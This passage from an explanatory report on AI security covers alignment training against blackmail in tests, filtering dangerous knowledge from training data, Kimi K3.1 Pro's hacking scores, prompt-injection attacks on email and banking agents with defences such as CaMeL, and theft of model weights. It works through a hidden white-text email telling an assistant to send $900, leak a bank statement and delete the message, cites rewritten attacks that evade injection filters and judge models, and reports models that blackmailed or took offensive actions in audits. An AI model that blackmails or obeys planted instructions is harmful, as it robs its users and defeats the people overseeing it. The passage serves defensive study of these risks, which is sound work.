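Training on these near-copies fixed the problem as measured by the test, but it did not reduce misconduct in separate audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such a repair can leave developers worse informed, because the test no longer detects a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

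A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better in the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

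In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training. This is good evidence that a repair can carry over to situations its designers did not include, which a patch for one missing check would never do.

But nobody can yet reliably predict which repairs will carry over to a new model. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The same repair can therefore affect two models differently, so a developer has to check it again on each new one.

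Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that a score of zero in their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. By May 2026, Anthropic had used these methods on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June and presumably had similar training, still took offensive actions in Anthropic's assessment of that summer's incidents.

### Leaving knowledge out

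Because a dangerous ability is hard to remove, a developer might try to prevent the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers) from scratch on a public collection of web text, after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main collection. A more selective version discarded only those that a small classifier then classified as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

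The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as before on other subjects. The researchers then simulated an attacker who had downloaded the weights. They trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the models still resisted learning it. They had no hidden ability for this training to restore. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. One explanation is that such safeguards mostly hide an ability, so a little more training can restore it.

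Protecting a model through the choice of its training data is security by design in the full sense, because the developer has to make that choice before training starts. Adding the same protection to a finished model would mean retraining it from scratch.

The protection has limits, though. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so anyone who can run a few hundred training steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. They note that the data sets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though these cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

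A filtered model can also use information that someone else supplies. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the combinations resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This matters more if the attacker needs the model to apply the passage than if reading it would have been enough.

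Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can be rude or obedient without any precise knowledge. If so, filtering might keep a model from learning how to grow a particular virus, but it wouldn't make the model refuse to help someone who already knew how.

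Anthropic has studied an alternative in which training confines dual-use knowledge, which has both good and harmful uses, to separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. A hospital's virologists, for example, could use a module that the public version lacks. Like filtering, this has to be planned before training.

### The hacking score of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to leave out of a model than virology, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company had noticed that its models got better at hacking as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the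 general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score.

Moonshot removed the security material from both stages, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security material included. Each model had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. Each received the source code and a short hint, and succeeded if it made the program run code of its choice.

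The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 solved 33.3%. Further training without the cuts would therefore have added 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but that may not stop an attacker who can try several flaws and needs only one way into a network.

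The resulting model was still very capable at hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, it matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated computer networks. No earlier open-weight model had reached this level, though neither it nor the closed model completed the institute's hardest network.

Moonshot's result does not settle whether data filtering works. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering from the start of training, whereas Moonshot started from a model that could already hack to some extent and filtered only the later stages. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a larger model may be better at inferring what was filtered out. A developer that filtered from the start might achieve more, but it might also have to remove so much material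 about how programs fail that the model became worse at fixing them.

Moonshot's stated aim was more limited. In *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Baptista (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets attention. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who wanted more than Kimi's 81% could download DeepSeek's model instead, so one company's restraint achieves little unless others do the same.

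### One service or many copies

Some models are easier to repair than ordinary software in one important respect. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter or replace the weights for every user at once, and users don't have to notice an announcement or restart a machine. If the developer has a filter ready within hours of learning of a new jailbreak, it can protect the whole service the same day.

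This speed makes up for some of the weaknesses of filters. A filter that stops each new attack within hours may be good enough if the attack has to succeed many times to do serious harm, but not if the attacker needs only one answer or one stolen file. Quick changes can also be risky, because a repair that makes the model refuse harmless requests affects all its users on the same day. Developers can reduce this risk by trying the change on a small share of traffic first, or by running it without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its newest filters.

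Releasing the weights gives up this advantage permanently. Baptista notes that a developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once its files have spread widely. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. People can also retrain their own copies to remove the safeguards, or run them without the developer's filters.

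Ordinary patching relies on users wanting the fix, and whether they want it depends on whom the flaw hurts. If a flaw lets a malicious web page take control of a company's agent, the company has a good reason to switch to the corrected model. But if the flaw lets users misuse the model, for example to write malware, those users have every reason to keep the old version.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI as calling the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Open release also has benefits, such as letting researchers study a model closely and companies keep their data on their own machines. Because an open release can't be undone, developers have reason to do more of the security work beforehand, while they can still change the data, retrain the model or decide not to publish it.

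A developer can also offer the model online for a while and release the weights later. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. That left up to twelve days to find serious problems while Moonshot could still withdraw the model. To match the 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's newest filters, Moonshot would have needed about 18 people working eight hours a day for twelve days.

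## Designing AI agents to withstand hostile instructions

Retraining a model may not fix a vulnerability, so developers who build an agent around it also have to limit what a successful attack can do.

### Orders and data in one stream

Suppose Helen has an AI assistant that can read her email, edit her calendar and send money from her bank account. She asks it to pay her plumber's invoice and put his next visit in her calendar. The plumber has emailed her a $240 invoice and a date for the visit. A thief has also sent her an email about plumbing. In one paragraph, written in white letters on a white background, the thief instructs any AI assistant to send $900 to the thief's account, forward Helen's latest bank statement to an outside address and delete the message. Helen can't see this paragraph, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the email.

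The software around the model combines the developer's instructions, Helen's request and the emails the assistant has opened into one long text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of this text. When its output includes a command, such as one to send $240 to a certain account, the software carries it out. The thief's paragraph is part of this text, so it can affect which command comes next. The developer can mark where each email begins and ends, and can train the model to give emails less authority, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey instructions in an email.

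Websites used to have a similar problem with databases. If a site pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could type something that the database would run as another command. Programmers solved this problem, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" of this kind. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre as saying that models don't distinguish data from instructions, so developers may never stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

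The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. For example, a thief who can't send money from Helen's account could trick her assistant, which has access, into sending it.

### Full access and a trained-in warning

In the simplest design, the assistant has all of Helen's access, and its developer has trained the model to distrust instructions in emails. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes this kind of training for the company's browser agent. After its automated testers discovered a new class of attacks, the company retrained the model against them and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

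Attackers have also improved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and listed some ordinary tasks, along with a statement that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time when the user asked for detailed research on that day's emails.

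Newer models resist hostile instructions much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested 949 attack cases against teams of agents with no protection beyond the model's own training. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. These attacks came from a standard benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that in a large test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. Even without adaptation, GPT-5.5's result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, a thief who emailed 100,000 people with assistants like Helen's might receive as many as 400 payments.

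The training is meant to make the assistant ignore the white paragraph and pay the plumber. If it fails, the assistant can still send the $900, forward the statement and delete the evidence.

### A filter in front of the model

A second design adds a program that checks each email before the model reads it and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes automated monitors that the company uses in a similar way, alongside training.

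Nasr and colleagues had already broken PIGuard and other filters with adapted attacks, but their search had access to the filters' confidence scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rewrite each planted instruction over six rounds, with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. PIGuard blocked every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

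The thief could also leave out the instructions. An email that says "Our bank details have changed" and gives a new account number contains no order to an AI, and a real plumber might send the same email. OpenAI says detecting such messages is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Legitimate emails also contain instructions. If the plumber writes "Please quote invoice number 311 with your payment", a strict filter may remove the sentence or the whole email. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Agents using either filter completed almost none of these tasks.

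### Deciding before reading

The third approach assumes that some hostile text will reach a model and deceive it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to build such agents, and the table applies them to Helen's assistant.

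| Pattern | How it works | What the thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing by email, but the assistant can't read the invoice either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any email | Change the amount, the account or the date |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each email and may return only a simple answer, such as yes or no | Get a false invoice counted as a real one |
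| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the emails | Falsify the information taken from the emails |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's request | Attack by email, since this pattern mainly guards against malicious requests |

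One of their case studies is an email and calendar assistant like Helen's, but without the bank account. Asking the user to approve every important action would stop many attacks, but an attacker could hide stolen data in an outgoing email as invisible characters. Approval is also harder on a smartwatch or through a voice interface. Planning first protects the order of actions but not the recipients or wording of emails. With separate planning and reading models, the reading model can still write a reply that contains the attacker's text.

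Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected these restrictions to make such an assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. Helen's request fits that expectation as long as the invoice is in the email. If the plumber sent a link to a payment page instead, a plan made in advance may not include the steps needed to open it.

### How CaMeL would pay the plumber

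Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern and also tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's components.

A privileged model receives Helen's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which in this case would do the following:

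1. Find the latest email from the plumber.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the amount, the account number and the date of the visit.
3. Send that amount to that account.
4. Add the visit to the calendar.

The quarantined model reads the email and returns the three values. It has no tools, so the white paragraph can make it return a wrong value but can't make it send anything.

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the three values as variables, and the privileged model can refer to them by name without reading them. The interpreter also tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike the tickets that Maria's word counter needed to open a file, they are attached to data.

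The last component is a set of security policies, which are short functions the developer writes. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the proposed action and the tags on its data to the relevant policy, which allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy could block an email that would send a bank statement to anyone not allowed to read it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a payment rule under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source.

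If the thief fakes the plumber's address, the program opens the wrong email. The assistant still won't forward the statement or delete the message, because the program doesn't include those steps. The quarantined model may return the thief's account number and an amount of $900, but both are tagged as coming from an email, so the policy blocks the payment.

The same policy would also block payment to the real plumber, because the $240 amount came from an email. A more practical policy might allow payments up to a limit to accounts Helen has already saved, and require her approval for any others.

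### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. An email may affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new branch. If Helen asked the agent to pay invoices under $300 and query larger ones, the plumber's figure would determine which it did. If the developer has also written policies, the interpreter enforces them on every tool call.

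Nothing guarantees that the data are true. The thief may be able to put a false date in the calendar or a false statement in a summary, and Helen may act on it herself.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one example, a program sets a variable to "rich", changes it to "poor" if Helen's balance is below $10,000, and sends an email if it still says "rich". CaMeL tags the variable as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is higher, the variable stays unchanged and untagged, so the email goes out and reveals that Helen has at least $10,000. The thief would need the privileged model to write such a program, which is difficult because that model normally never reads the thief's text. Even so, nobody had proved that CaMeL's tracking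 was sound. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language whose tracking they proved sound, using a computer to check the proofs.

Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where the data came from could not settle whether to pay, because the user had told the agent to follow the file. The same problem appeared in the original evaluation of CaMeL, and Debenedetti and colleagues considered it outside their threat model.

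Combining secure agents can also produce an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, each separately protected by CaMeL. They asked the team to send a summary to Julie on the messaging service Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The coordinator never read the instruction, but it put the summary containing it into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the data to both places.

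One proposed defense gives each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its planning model can't read. In its developers' tests across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate inputs.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they have to look at untrusted content to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents and adds checks on what appears on the screen. Some advertisements disguised as cookie notices still got past these checks.

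### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in outside tests, but the amount of ordinary work it prevented varied. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel. Without CaMeL, the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed an average of 71% of them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%. The two figures come from different models and set-ups, so the difference between them only roughly indicates how much ordinary work CaMeL prevents.

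Garby and colleagues separated the effect of planning first from that of the policies. In 97 of 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain, so planning first should usually be enough to stop it. The policies mattered for the other 47. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but its success on ordinary tasks fell by about half, to 37.5%. Many tasks had the same difficulty as the plumber's invoice, where the agent must act on a figure from an untrusted file.

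In a separate test, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on workplace tasks for teams of agents and found that, even with no policies, it reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, and such code is easy to get wrong. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so this part of the loss may continue to shrink as models get better at programming. Better models won't help when a policy forbids the action the user wants.

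Tasks that require a change of plan are another source of failure. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, whereas all 60 of their own tasks do. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. AgentDojo results therefore probably understate how often CaMeL would fail to complete open-ended requests.

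Several designs from 2026 relax some of CaMeL's strictness to complete more tasks. *SecureClaw* lets the agent choose each action after seeing the last result, and completed 59 of the 97 tasks with few successful attacks. *Kairos* enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the systems it acts on. When there was no attack, it completed 51.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 53.3% for an unprotected agent. It reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but during attacks it completed only 37.1% of the user's tasks, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent. Both sets of results come from the designs' own developers.

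*CaMeLoT* keeps CaMeL's protections and also checks the program before it runs. If the program could break a rule, the privileged model receives an example of how that could happen and can try again. For Helen, the new program might include a step that asks for her approval instead of stopping halfway through the job.

A low attack success rate is not very informative without the share of tasks completed, because attacks would also fail against an agent with no tools. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that gives the agent only the tools it seems to need. On banking tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 25% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without the defence.

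### Agents that people buy for their access

One objection is that people buy agents for the broad access these designs take away. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would "love to get that kind of help" but doesn't trust Dots or Meta's competing agent, Muse, with his email or bank details. Many customers will be less cautious, and they may leave a company whose agent refuses half of their requests for one with a more permissive agent.

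The objection is strongest for vague requests. Ma and colleagues compared fully specified requests with ones that let outside content determine the action, such as "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list". With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on the fully specified requests and 54.2% of the time on the open-ended ones. OpenAI has advised users of its agents not to give broad instructions to review their email and take whatever action is needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. But Dots are always on, and their users give them goals to pursue, so they will often have to work out what to do themselves.

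CaMeL also has this problem. Garby and colleagues asked it to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. It wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so with the policies off, the attacker could choose the action.

Still, broad access is less dangerous if the agent can't use all of it at once. OpenAI analyses attacks by looking for a source, through which the attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. Helen's inbox is a source, and paying from her bank account is a sink. An assistant can safely read thousands of emails if it can't send anything out, and it can safely pay any saved bill if no email can change the account number. This applies least privilege to each task, and it restricts the assistant much less than keeping it out of the inbox altogether.

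OpenAI also compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so software limits the size of the refunds. Helen's bank could similarly limit the assistant to sending $300 a week to new accounts without her approval. A thief who completely controlled the assistant could then take up to $300 a week this way until she noticed.

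Approval requests work best when they are rare. Suppose the assistant takes 600 actions a month, including four payments to new accounts. If it asks about every action, Helen will get about 20 requests a day and soon stop reading them. If it asks only about the four payments, she will get about one a week and have a good reason to check the account number. CaMeL's tags can help by showing which payments depend on something a stranger wrote.

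OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes some such measures. Each Dot has its own computer and works only in the apps its user connects, users can set their own rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts. How much protection the check adds depends on how it works. A persuasive email cannot change a fixed payment limit, but it could also deceive a second model that judges each action. Ma and colleagues found this weakness in DRIFT, a defence that uses a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Rewriting the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT, though to at most 9%.

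Helen could reasonably let her assistant manage her calendar on vague instructions, because she can correct a wrong appointment. She often can't recover money or a bank statement once a thief has it, so for those she should name the payee or approve the action herself. David C advises in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

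## Protecting model weights

All the protection for model weights has to work before a theft, because nobody can limit what a thief does with a copied model. Helen's bank, by contrast, can still limit what an assistant sends after someone has deceived it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million with the cost of running such a model, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, described how his research group removed them from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars (Ladish, 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*).

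### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers had already used most of them against real targets. A company that invests heavily against one kind of attack gains little protection against the others, and a thief needs only one method that works.

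RAND then defined five levels of security by the attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | A measure RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff computers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
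| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states care most about | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Whether these layers are really independent depends on the architecture, as it did for the three layers that shared a login service.

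The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operations. RAND concluded that level 5 was not possible in 2024.

### What companies have reached

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3. *Security*, a later talk about data centres and weights, mentions that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would not meet level 2.

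The assessments reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. It also said that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that no other leading developer met that standard either. Anthropic's report is stronger evidence than the outside assessments, since a company has little reason to understate its own security.

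The levels depend on what attackers can do, and attackers have improved, so these estimates don't show that the companies failed to strengthen their defences over almost three years. RAND associated large stocks of zero-days with states, but AI can now find flaws quickly, so some criminal groups may have such stocks too. A company would then need better defences just to stay at level 3.

Suppliers are another weakness. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but thieves could also try to reach the weights through a supplier. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into some of the less secure companies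 that worked on it.

### Decisions that take years

A company can move weights off laptops in days, but the measures for level 5 take much longer. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out which of these measures companies have to start now. Its participants include security staff from AI companies, chip providers and data-centre operators. Its first draft standard (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*) covers only measures that companies cannot add "on short notice". The goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach level 5 within six months of deciding to.

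The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Chips are probably the hardest part to change later. In many servers an ordinary processor, the host, controls the AI chips and can read their memory, so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights. The draft calls for AI chips that can block the host's access, decrypt the weights only inside themselves and run only approved code. Manufacturers have to include these features before they send the design to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of them, but their memory isolation still depends on the host's processor. Commercial chip makers also don't promise protection against physical attacks.

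For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the US government's rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, normally without windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which can reveal what they are processing. Builders can install all this fairly easily in an empty hall, but adding it later may mean shutting down a data centre that customers are using.

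The layout of the network affects where a company can build data centres. The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site and run only tested and signed code. No network may directly connect two enclaves, so staff would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. A company that trains one model across several distant data centres might have to stop doing so, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet know a good alternative.

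Staff also need time to adjust. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks at each level, and requires two authorised people to be present wherever staff can reach the protected network. Companies can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, so they may need government help. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If 500 researchers have worked directly with the weights for years, cutting that number to 30 means rebuilding the tools the other 470 rely on.

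### Eighteen days through a narrow link

Limiting the rate at which data can leave the servers slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. A thief could copy the weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 27 minutes. If hardware capped the link at 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about 18 and a half days. A software cap would be weaker, because an attacker who controls the servers could switch it off.

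The security team has a much better chance of noticing a theft that lasts 18 days, but if nobody notices, the thief still gets the model. The thief could also compress the weights first. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 makes the copy somewhat worse but cuts the time to less than five days.

A lower cap would help more. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the research group IAPS, puts China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A cap of about 0.76 megabits a second would make an undetected theft of the uncompressed weights take eight months.

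Whether a company can accept such a cap depends on how much data its service must send. At about four bytes of text per token, 10 megabits a second carries 312,500 tokens a second, enough for 6,250 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Serving a million people at once at that speed takes 1.6 gigabits a second, which could let an attacker copy out the weights in less than three hours.

The company could divide the service among 160 enclaves, each with its own copy of the weights and its own 10-megabit link. This works if the thief gets into only one. A thief who controls all 160 can take a different piece of the weights from each and still have the full set in under three hours.

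A company can better protect its weights by sending out less text. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model produces 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 tokens of answer, sending only the answer reduces the outgoing text by a factor of 11. The company can then lower the cap by the same factor, so the theft that took 18 days would take about 200. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning or summarising results inside the enclave. But if customers have already built products that read the full reasoning, the company will have to break those products or keep the higher cap.

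RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a very low cap is workable for a model used only by a few hundred of the company's own researchers but not for a popular chatbot. The draft standard is mainly meant for such internal models. The network it describes has no public part, and its main example is a company close to automating its own AI research.

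### Distillation

Distillation avoids the cap because the distiller collects answers that the service is supposed to send. If a rival wanted a billion tokens of answers to train its own model, it would need about four gigabytes of text, or 0.2% of the size of the weights. The 10-megabit link could carry that in under an hour. If the rival spread its questions over 1,000 accounts for a month, each account would receive about 33,000 tokens a day, less than many ordinary customers would use.

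In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six companies based in China of industrial-scale distillation attacks on AI models. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Developers commonly distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The accusation is about distilling someone else's model without permission. It is hard to tell how much a company gains this way, because it will also have trained its model on other data.

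Developers can make distillation harder. RAND's level 3 includes a limit on how many requests one set of credentials can make, although a distiller can open more accounts. Hiding the model's reasoning gives the distiller less to learn from and lets the developer set a lower cap on outgoing data. The surest defence is for a company to keep its best model for its own research instead of selling access to it, but this gives outsiders more reason to steal the weights.

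A thief could also steal the knowledge of how to train such a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Capping how much data a network link can carry does not prevent this. But the thief would still need the data and computing power to train the model, whereas stolen weights are ready to use.

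### Whether better security makes the race worse

*Hot Take*, a post by Jordan on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that securing AI companies might do harm by encouraging a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could gain a profit or military advantage by training one, so only philanthropists would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Jordan places the real world somewhere in between and concludes that each improvement in security should make racing more attractive.

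Jordan also points out that if this argument were right, investors would avoid companies that governments can steal from, yet OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion.

One explanation is that theft takes only part of the profit. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to build. It will earn $30 billion if nobody steals it and $15 billion if somebody does, because the thief still has to find chips and customers. Better security that cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10% raises expected earnings from $22.5 billion to $28.5 billion. Jordan is right that security makes the investment more attractive, but the company would build this model even if theft were certain.

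If a more expensive model cost $25 billion and would earn the same amounts, the company would build it only with the better security. So the effect Jordan describes could be real for the largest projects, which may also be the most dangerous.

Ladish's talk gives a reason to accept that risk. Many plans for handling very capable AI depend on the developer being cautious, and people willing to steal a model are less likely to be cautious with it. They may also be under pressure to catch up. In the earlier post *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim expected better security to reduce competitive pressure, the opposite of Jordan's prediction. A company can slow down more easily if its rivals can't catch up by stealing its models. Neither side has measured these effects, and better security could both increase investment and make the leader less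 hurried.

Jordan leaves misuse out of the argument but accepts that misuse makes the case for security much stronger. The post suggests that companies with obviously poor security might decide not to create dangerous abilities. Anthropic's behaviour is evidence against this, because it had already released several models stronger than Claude Opus 4 by the time it admitted in August 2026 that its security was inadequate for models at that level.

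Spying could also make a race less intense by showing a government that its rival is far behind. But a spy could learn that from a few emails or test results, so this is no reason to leave the weights easy to copy.

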